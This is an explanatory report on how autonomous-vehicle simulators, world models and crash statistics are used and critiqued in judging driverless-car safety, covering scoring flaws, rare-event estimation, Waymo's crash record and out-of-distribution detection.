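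It is unclear how much the small score differences at the top of the leaderboard mean. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that in 5,000 of the dataset's recorded scenes, 4.2% of the tracks contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset covers ordinary driving, so nearly all these collisions must be labelling errors. Collisions and road departures make up half the score, so a model can score higher by reproducing the errors. When Cornelisse scored the recorded tracks with every collision and road departure removed, they received only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

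The score also doesn't measure how often a simulated car collides within one run. On scenes without labelling errors, a perfect copy of the recording scored 0.82. Adding a single collision to each of the 32 runs cut this to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of one run hardly changed it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving scored higher for realism, at 0.755, than policies that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) sensibly reports rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations separately.

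### How an average score hides rare behaviour

Suppose that in one encounter in 100,000, the driver ahead stops dead for no visible reason. The true probability is p = 10⁻⁵, but the model gives this behaviour only q = 10⁻⁶, a tenth of that. If the model is right about everything else, its average log-likelihood falls short of a perfect model's by

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ − 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats per sample.

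A nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural. The first term is the penalty when the driver stops abruptly. The second is a small reward in all other encounters, because the model has moved probability from abrupt stops to the behaviour that did occur.

If the automated car crashes in half of the encounters with a sudden stop, a million real encounters would contain about ten sudden stops and five crashes. A million simulated encounters would contain one sudden stop and, on average, half a crash. The estimated crash rate from this behaviour would be a tenth of the real rate, although the two models' average scores are almost identical.

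Even a large test set may not reveal the error. The Waymo challenge has about 45,000 test scenes. If each contains one such encounter, there is a 64% chance that none includes a sudden stop, and the wrong model then scores slightly better than the right one. If one scene includes a sudden stop, it can change the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only about 0.00002, much less than the 0.0006 gap between the top two entries in the 2025 results. Simulating each scene 32 times doesn't help much either, because even a perfect model would produce a sudden stop in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 32 simulations.

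A learned model could also overestimate rare behaviour without the calculation above revealing it. A model that gave the sudden stop ten times too much probability would lose only 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ nats per sample, which is also too little to notice, and the estimated crash rate would be ten times too high. But there are reasons to expect underestimates. A network of limited size gains more from fitting common behaviour, and some generators discard the least likely movements before drawing one, which reduces the probability of a rare movement to zero.

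### Distortions from recordings and long simulations

Events occur at different frequencies in recorded driving data than on the road, because companies and researchers select what to record and use. Test fleets drive in chosen cities and mostly in weather their makers allow, and companies keep only some of the footage. A dataset of ordinary driving may contain no crashes, so a model trained on it learns about collisions mainly from labelling errors. Researchers also often pick scenes with a lot of interaction, which can make some events too common in the data.

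A recording also shows only how people reacted to what the recording car did. The simplest simulations replay other road users' movements exactly as recorded, so those road users do not react to the tested car. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this method because the movements are real and repeatable, and acknowledges this limitation. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the replayed car behind may hit it.

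Zhang and colleagues measured how well learned models fix this. They took 2,636 scenes and replaced the recorded car's path with a different but feasible one, such as a lane change or an early stop. With the other road users replayed from the recording, 83% of the scenes contained a collision. The researchers then let six learned models control the other road users. They counted the average number of road users per scene that hit the automated car and were at fault:

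| Model | Model controls all vehicles | Automated car follows a different path |
|---|---|---|
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CAT-K | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All six models did better than replay, which averaged 0.98. But for the three most realistic models, collisions rose 11- to 15-fold when they no longer controlled the automated car. A model that controls every vehicle, as in the Waymo challenge, can coordinate them and never has to respond to a car it doesn't control. Part of the increase comes from harder scenes. The test also has no human baseline, and the automated car follows a fixed path without trying to avoid collisions, so 0.14 does not estimate how often simulated drivers would crash in normal use. *AutoWorld* (2026), a newer simulator that also learns from three-dimensional occupancy data,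 tests reactions to a planner as well as realism.

Simulated drivers who give way too readily make a car that drives aggressively look safe. This is worse for safety testing than simulated drivers who react too little, which makes a safe car look dangerous. Human drivers may also behave differently towards automated cars than towards each other. For example, drivers left smaller gaps when they cut in ahead of Waymo cars than ahead of human-driven ones, and a model trained only on human traffic would miss this difference.

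Errors also build up the longer a simulation runs. Updating the simulated drivers' plans less often reduces this drift, and earlier studies found that it improved realism in the Waymo challenge. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, simulated drivers generally reacted better when their plans were updated more than once a second, because the automated car's movements affected those plans sooner. The update rate that best matches recorded traffic can therefore be unsuitable for testing an automated car.

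Finally, a planner can exploit any errors that remain. Suppose a developer compares 100 policies that would each complete 80% of trips on real roads, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest-scoring policy will appear to complete about 87.5% of trips, but it will do no better than the others on real roads. Reinforcement learning searches through far more possibilities, and if simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the policy learns to cut in.

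The test software can also inflate a score. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that on the Bench2Drive routes, the controller overrides the model under test and steers towards the next target point, so the score partly reflects steering that did not come from the model.

### World models that generate sensor data

Simulators usually represent road users as boxes moving on a map, so they cannot test whether the car's cameras would detect them. World models can also generate the camera images. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one built by Wayve, a British developer of driving software. GAIA-2 takes past video from cameras all around the car and settings for the car's speed and steering, the weather, the time of day, the road layout, the positions of other road users and the country (Britain, the United States or Germany). It then generates the video that those cameras would record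 next.

Anthony Hu, one of its developers, explains that GAIA-2 learns by flow matching on compressed video. In the usual form of this method, training mixes a real compressed clip z with random noise ε:

z_τ = τz + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real clip). The network receives the mixture and the settings c, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the clip by minimising

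‖v(z_τ, τ, c) − (z − ε)‖².

To generate a new clip, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. The training loss is an average over clips, so if an event appears in only one clip in 100,000, the model can depict it badly while barely raising the loss. Engineers can use the settings to request rare events much more often than they occur, but this does not make the depiction more accurate.

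The Waymo World Model generates matching laser readings (lidar) as well as video. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and it learned to produce the laser readings through further training. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the scene or a written description, so they can replay a real encounter and check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Waymo shows simulated tornadoes, floods and a vehicle driving the wrong way, but its announcement includes no figures on how closely simulated outcomes match real ones. The company acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable. When Genie 3 came out in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes, according to *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief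 (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing simulated and real results

The most direct way to test a simulator is to run the same software in it and on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the carmaker's driving policy this way. The simulated ranking matched the ranking in real vehicles, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because versions with better simulated scores had fewer of these events on the road.

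These results are encouraging, but they come from only six versions, and a 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. Xiaomi also ran the test itself and gives the two behaviours as examples, so other behaviours may match less well. Like the correlation between synthetic and real snow, these correlations can help in choosing between versions but not in estimating how often any of them will crash, because a simulator that underestimated every version's rate of dangerous lane changes by a factor of ten would have the same correlation with the road tests.

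ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports similar claims for GAIA-3, which Wayve introduced in December 2025. Wayve says early studies show that simulated tests closely match real driving results, and that the new model has cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold. The rejection rate presumably measures how many generated tests are unusable, and a usable test can still have the wrong outcome. Wayve is working with Warwick Manufacturing Group, a university research department, on validation.

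Some studies test only a simulator's images. *Beyond the Benchmark* gave a planner real camera frames and the same frames after its simulator had processed them. The endpoints of the four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. That is a good result for image quality, but this planner makes a new plan about every half second, so if the differences are spread evenly, about one go-or-stop decision per minute will differ. The comparison also does not test whether the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

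Independent tests of world models exist, but they mostly don't measure whether a planner's results in a generated world match its results on real roads. *WorldLens* (2025) has a planner drive in closed loop through generated video until the car reaches its destination, hits something or leaves the road. This shows whether the generated world stays consistent enough to drive in, but not whether the same planner would have failed on the same real street. A failure may also come from either the planner or the video. The Stanford brief concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. It warns that a generated world can look flawless and still be wrong, and that any system trained in it will learn the error.

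### New events or new combinations

Developers argue that generated events can make up for the rare ones missing from recorded driving. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International cites American figures of one crash about every 535,000 miles, with only 0.064% of crashes into trees. At that rate, a car hits a tree about once every 840 million miles, while Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by early 2026. Waymo also argues that most driving simulators learn only from their owner's road data, whereas Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of videos. Genie 3 has probably learned from many videos how elephants look and walk, even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one.

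The opposing view is that a generator can only rearrange what its training data contained. *ECoSim* (2026), for example, creates unusual traffic scenes by taking one recorded road user's behaviour and giving it to another in a similar situation. A video model recombines its data less visibly, but it has no separate source of facts about how a flooded road affects tyres or how a frightened driver steers. Engineers also have to think of most rare events before they can request them, as someone did with Waymo's elephant.

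Both views are partly right, but the Tempe crash suggests that new combinations of familiar elements are more useful than the second view implies. Uber's engineers were familiar with pedestrians, bicycles and roads without crosswalks. A simulator that combined them could have exposed the fault before the crash, provided it also reproduced the unstable classifications from the real sensors. Self-play, in which simulated drivers learn by trial and error among copies of themselves, can produce manoeuvres that no recording contains, though people might not make them. Recombination helps much less with behaviour that depends on something absent from the data, such as how people will treat a new kind of vehicle.

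Neither method shows how often an event happens on real roads. Suppose a car crashes in 20% of simulations in which the driver ahead stops suddenly. If the simulation is accurate, this result can help engineers improve the car. But the rate of these crashes on real roads is 20% of the rate at which drivers ahead stop suddenly, and a generator that produces sudden stops on request contains no information about that rate.

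## Estimating how much remains unseen

Engineers can measure how often drivers ahead stop for no visible reason only by counting such stops in real traffic. To argue that a fleet is safe, they also need an estimate for the hazards that nobody has encountered yet. They can make one from the record of past events, provided the roads and the software stay much the same.

### Known and unknown hazards

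The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, treats safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. It is mainly about faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers cases in which nothing has broken. Kodiak, a developer of driverless lorries, describes its subject as hazards that arise when a system performs correctly but encounters unexpected conditions. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

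| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road | An overturned lorry that the detector is known to miss |
| Unknown | A sofa in the fast lane that nobody listed, but for which the car would stop | An object that nobody listed and that the car would hit |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car as well as the road, so a software update can move a scenario from one column to the other. Engineers try to find the unknown hazards and then remove them by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain. They can list the scenarios in the top row, but they have to rely on statistics for those in the bottom row.

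### What a clean record proves

If hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of meeting none in n miles is e^(−rn). This probability is e^(−3), or about 5%, when r is 3/n, and it is smaller when r is higher. An engineer who sees no events in n miles can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. If one death occurs during the test, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

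Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take 100 cars about 400 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts this arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove at the same speed for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years.

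Some engineers want far stronger evidence. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible to reach with today's AI components. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph. The rate is about 27 times lower than the death rate for human driving at the same speed.

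### Ten thousand rare hazards

The rule of three applies to a record with no failures, but test fleets do meet hazards, and their engineers fix them. How much these fixes help depends on how many kinds of hazard there are.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazardous event, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles. In 100 million miles, the fleet meets about 1,000 events. Its probability of meeting a given kind at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so it sees about 952 kinds. If the engineers fix all of these perfectly, 9,048 kinds remain, and the rate of hazardous events falls by only about 9.5%, to one every 110,000 miles.

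The engineers don't know that there are 10,000 kinds, but they can still find out how badly they are doing. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds not yet observed, here the chance that the next event is of a new kind. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ f₁/N,

where N is the number of events and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. In the example about 905 kinds appear once, 45 appear twice and one or two appear three times. The estimate is 905/1,000, or about 90%, and the true value is also about 90%.

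The estimate works because the next event should be new about as often as a recorded event is the only one of its kind. In this example, 905 of the 1,000 events are the only one of their kind, so each of them would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If kind i makes up a share p_i of all events, the expected missing mass is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^N and the expected value of f₁/N is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). The two are almost equal when no single kind is very common, however the shares are otherwise distributed. With 1,000 events, the estimate in this example will usually be within about three percentage points of the true value.

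The Good–Turing estimate also gives a rate. After the fixes, the fleet will encounter an event of an unseen kind once every 110,000 miles (100 million miles divided by the 905 kinds).

Waiting until the fleet has seen every kind of event is impractical. If K kinds are equally likely, the coupon-collector formula shows that seeing them all takes an average of K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) random draws. For K = 10,000 this is about 97,900 events, and the fleet would have to drive nearly 10 billion miles to encounter that many. Finding the last missing kind alone takes a billion miles on average.

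### A heavy tail or a light one

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them come from a huge number of individually rare kinds. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise and meets each kind about ten times in testing. The second faces 100,000 kinds and meets only 1% of them, so fixing those extends the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

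The same comparison applies to the example of 10,000 hazards. In each column below, the car starts with one hazardous event per 100,000 miles and drives 100 million miles, and its engineers fix every kind of hazard it encounters.

| | 10,000 kinds, each once per billion miles | 100 kinds, each once per 10 million miles | 5,000 of the rare kinds and 50 of the common ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass before the fixes | 90% | Under 0.01% | 45% |
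| Miles per event after the fixes | 110,000 | Most likely no events left | 221,000 |

With 100 kinds, the fleet would on average encounter them all within about 52 million miles. In the mixed case, the first 100 million miles more than double the distance between events, but the next 100 million add only about a tenth. A developer who extrapolated from the early progress would greatly overestimate later improvement.

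Data from real roads are needed to tell which column resembles them, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide. Ordinary software may be similar. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), Edward Adams studied faults in large IBM systems and found that more than 60% of them each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing one such fault would prevent very few failures. By 2026, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman thought companies had learned from experience that there were too many rare cases to catch them all, and that the question was whether they could catch enough.

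The table is also optimistic because it assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else. Koopman warns that retraining on a rare case sometimes fails to correct the behaviour, and negative flips, where an update breaks something that worked before, have been measured in driving planners.

### Measuring how many scenarios a dataset covers

Developers have mostly tried to measure coverage more directly, by sorting scenarios into categories and checking how many categories their data or tests contain. Florian Hauer and colleagues turned the coupon-collector problem into such a check in 2019. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, describe how it works:

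1. Sort the recorded scenarios into categories and note how common each one is.
2. Add one imaginary category with a small probability, such as 1 in 10,000.
3. Simulate random draws until every category has come up, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

A dataset with at least that many scenarios counts as complete, with 95% confidence, for categories more common than the imaginary one. For Hauer's artificial data and a probability of 1 in 10,000, the required number was about 30,000 scenarios. The rule of three gives the same number (3 ÷ 0.0001), because the imaginary category is the rarest and usually the last to appear.

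Roßberg and colleagues applied the check to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network compressed each three-second scenario into a short list of numbers and assigned it to the nearest entry in a catalogue, which it learned at the same time. Whether there were enough recordings depended on the size of the catalogue. With an imaginary category of probability 1 in 1,000, the check required 3,853 scenarios for a catalogue of 64 categories, so the 9,841 in the training set were more than enough. For 128 categories it required 29,986, about three times as many as the training set contained.

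The likely reason is that the finer catalogue had a category with only one recording. Its estimated probability would be about 1 in 10,000, and the rule of three then gives roughly 30,000 recordings. Hauer's group had found that the number of categories made little difference, but Roßberg and colleagues found that it did, and they had no reliable way to choose the number. They had also balanced the data so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane, so the frequencies don't match those on a real motorway.

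Graphs are a more transparent way to define categories. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represented each road user as a point and linked the points by relations such as "follows", "drives beside" and "comes towards". They defined 18 patterns by hand, including a car cutting in and a row of cars at a junction, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from American cities and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA. The patterns accounted for 62% of the road users.

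The method is good at finding types of scenes that a simulation underrepresents. A car pulling out from behind another at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Scenes that combined following with overtaking made up 15.2% of the real data and 1.8% of the simulated data. The method cannot find types of scenes that are also missing from the real recordings.

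Counting is faster when a model labels the scenes. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used 68 types of conflict from an American study of human driving, such as a car turning across another's path. It fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes, used that model to label 80,000 more, and trained a small network to reproduce the model's labels from data that the car's perception system already computes. The small network scored 0.80 on a measure that combines missed and false labels (1 is perfect), against 0.84 for the large model. It took 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. However, the network may miss a conflict with an object that the perception system never detected, and the list of conflicts leaves out single-vehicle accidents.

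### What a coverage score counts

All these scores count categories that someone chose, or that an algorithm formed after someone chose how many to form. Suppose an analyst sorts the 10,000 kinds of hazard in the worked example into 100 categories of 100 kinds each. After 100 million miles, each category has occurred about ten times, and the chance that the fleet has encountered them all is 99.5%. Coverage is then 100% and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is close to zero, even though nine out of ten future events will be of a kind the fleet has never encountered.

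The broad categories do no harm if a fix for one kind also works for the other 99. A car that learns to stop for a lorry lying on its side may well stop for one on its roof. But Koopman gives an example in which a fix for one kind does not work for another. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding up a stop sign both involve a person, a pole and a sign. The car should wait for the pedestrian to cross and then drive on, but it should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign. The count does not show whether a fix will carry over within a category. A clustering network makes the problem worse, because it assigns even a completely new kind of scenario to the nearest existing category.

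Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing therefore needs a statistical foundation. Even with full coverage, the remaining risk is unknown. They propose estimating the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario,

θ = Σ θ_i·Op_i,

where θ_i is the probability that the car fails in category i, and Op_i is how often that category occurs on the road. If the car fails in one cut-in out of 1,000, and cut-ins make up 2% of scenarios, they contribute two failures per 100,000 scenarios. A coverage score supplies neither number.

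The same reasoning shows that ordinary driving can find a fault more reliably than carefully chosen tests. Suppose 10,000 tests are spread equally over 100 categories, and a fault appears in 1% of the scenarios in one category. The 100 tests in that category have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If only one real scenario in 10,000 belongs to the category, 10,000 random scenarios would have only a 1% chance of finding it, so the chosen tests are far better. But if one real scenario in five belongs to the category, random driving almost certainly finds the fault, while the equal spread uses 99% of its tests on other categories.

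Zhao and colleagues also suggest certifying a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate on real roads. In their illustration, near misses occur in 3.4% of 500 road scenarios, and an improved simulator passes with 2.9% because the tolerance is two percentage points. That tolerance would be useless for crashes that happen once in a million scenarios. They acknowledge that a small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so a simulator that also misses them could pass.

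### Whether a safe car needs full coverage

There is a good case that the missing mass matters less than it seems. A fleet on real roads meets unlisted hazards as often as they occur there, so its crash count already includes the crashes they cause. In the worked example, the car has ten hazardous events per million miles. If one in 20 of these injured someone (an invented figure), the car would have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in its cities at 3.77, so the car would be far safer than they are even with 90% of its hazards still undiscovered.

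Waymo's own record is the best evidence for this view. The company compared 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, with human driving in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
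| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes that other drivers caused. The benchmark comes from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction.

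The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It also varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is much higher.

### What critics say about the comparison

Some critics doubt that the evidence is strong enough to show that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026) takes this view in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* and adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees. It concedes that only Waymo's researchers had done some of the analyses, although others could have used the data.

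The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has since made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco, and they were 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

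The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. The study excludes freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its figures also count people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This answers most of the objection about empty cars but doesn't address the exclusion of freeways.

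The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted, and the benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate crash rates in the same way for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers, because there is no reliable mileage data for either group. Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other hired cars, and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but significantly more crashes that were serious. Miller (2026) rejects that conclusion. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that a few more or fewer could change any such ratio substantially.

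Another objection accepts the average crash rate but holds that it is not enough to judge whether automated cars are safe. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical in which automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a car that was speeding through a red light. Few people would accept this, although it would save 30,000 lives a year. An average crash rate measures how much harm remains, but not who suffers it. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier finds compelling both the argument that robotaxis could save lives and a critic's comparison with medicine, where a company cannot skip the rules for drug trials by arguing that patients would have died anyway.

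### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. Even if none of the three was fatal, a fleet with the average driver's death rate would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's death rate is probably lower than the average driver's, because its serious injury rate is much lower and both kinds of harm tend to come from violent collisions, but the miles driven so far are too few to prove it.

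Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations leave out any fatal crash that a machine would cause but a person would not.

The evidence for new cities is indirect. By September 2026 Waymo had opened its service in Houston, Dallas and Nashville, which are not in the comparison. According to Quartz (2026), analysts cautioned that the cars had driven only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that none of its five areas has appreciable snowfall. A hazard that occurs once in a billion miles in Phoenix might occur once in a million in a snowy city. The Good–Turing estimate would not reflect this difference, because it assumes that the next event comes from the same distribution as the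 earlier ones. Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and notes that, even if true, they would not apply to other companies.

Software updates raise the same difficulty in the cities that Waymo already serves. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research, that most of the miles are recent, and that it tests each release before deployment.

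A single software release covers enough miles to reveal a large rise in injury crashes, but not a doubling of serious ones. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet drove about 4 million miles a week that spring. A release that stayed on every car for four weeks would cover 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo's cars about 11, so Waymo would soon detect a release that was no better than human drivers. But if an update doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, the expected number in those four weeks would rise only from 0.18 to 0.35, and the most likely count would be zero either way. Waymo would have to catch such a change in pre-release tests, which can include only scenarios that its engineers have recorded, imagined or generated.

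## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

When a car meets a hazard that no test included, it has to detect while driving that its surroundings no longer match its training data or its environment model. One way to do this is out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs that are unlike the training data. After an alarm, the system can slow down, hand over to a driver, ask a person at a remote centre for help, or stop. If it cannot continue safely, it should reach a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. All these responses take time and have drawbacks, so alarms have to come early but not too often.

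### What the detectors measure

The detector that requires the least computation raises an alarm when the network's highest class probability is low. Those probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. If a clear image gives three classes the scores 10, 2 and 1, and a strange image gives them 2, −6 and −7, the differences are the same, so the top probability is 99.95% for both. The energy score, an alternative, is based on ln Σ e^(z_c), where z_c is the score of class c. This is about 10 for the clear image and 2 for the strange one, so the two can be distinguished. But this method works only if strange images produce lower scores, and ordinary training does not ensure that.

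Another approach is to train several networks from different random starts and measure how much their predictions differ. A common measure is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. If one network gives "stopped object" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the result is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both give it 0.5, the result is zero because the predictions are identical, even though each is uncertain. The method needs several times the computing power of a single network, and it misses errors that all the networks share. For example, networks trained on the same recordings may all classify the white roof of an overturned lorry as sky.

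Both methods also fail to flag objects that an object detector misses, such as the pedestrians YOLO11m missed at night, because those objects receive no score.

A detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, the list of numbers f that the network computes inside itself. The usual formula is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. It measures distance in units of the normal spread. If one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 1, an offset of 5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. The weakness is that a network keeps only the features that helped with its training task. If nothing in training required it to tell a lorry's roof from a blank wall, the two may have almost the same features, and the distance will be small.

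Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image and redraw it. A poor copy suggests that the original is unlike the training data, but simple images are easy to redraw even when they are unfamiliar, and fog makes images simpler. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem in 2019, when generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Prediction methods compare a model's prediction with what happens next. Like Mitsch and Platzer's model monitor, they can detect a change in physics only after it has begun to affect the car.

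Checks of the operational design domain (ODD) are simpler. Software compares the car's position, speed, rainfall and estimated visibility with the declared limits. Engineers can inspect these rules. Seshia's introspective environment modelling would derive similar checks from what the system needs. ODD checks miss any condition that the ODD does not list or that no sensor measures. They also test conditions one at a time for one car, so every car in a city can pass even when something unusual is happening to all of them.

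Large vision-language models can describe what is odd about a scene, such as a lorry on its side, even if nobody listed it as a hazard. They are slower, and a car at 25 m/s travels 25 m in the second it waits for an answer. They can also be wrong about the sensors they depend on, as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually was in the tests by Yan and colleagues. It nearly always chose caution in poor visibility, but that result does not show how often it would choose caution on a clear day.

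### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be recognised

All these detectors learn what is normal from familiar data and then have to recognise inputs unlike any in that data. Zhen Fang and colleagues formalised this problem in 2022. In their formulation, all training examples come from one distribution, D_in. During use, some inputs come from a second distribution, D_out, and the detector has to decide which distribution each input came from.

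No detector can always be right if familiar and unfamiliar conditions can produce the same input. The lorry hidden behind another vehicle is an example, because the sensor readings are the same as on a clear road. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved several impossibility theorems of this general kind in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but also found that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

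Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when the distributions of normal and unfamiliar inputs never produce the same input. Training examples leave gaps, however many there are, and an input in a gap might be a normal one missing from the recordings or an unfamiliar one. Infinitely many pairs of distributions fit the same examples, and no single detection rule works for all of them.

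Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every normal one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar one, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri show that engineers can set the number of training examples in advance if the normal inputs also lie within a region of known size. That number can be enormous, since three features with ten distinguishable levels each have 1,000 combinations and 20 such features have 10²⁰. Real images fill only a small part of such a space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have properties that make detection easier.

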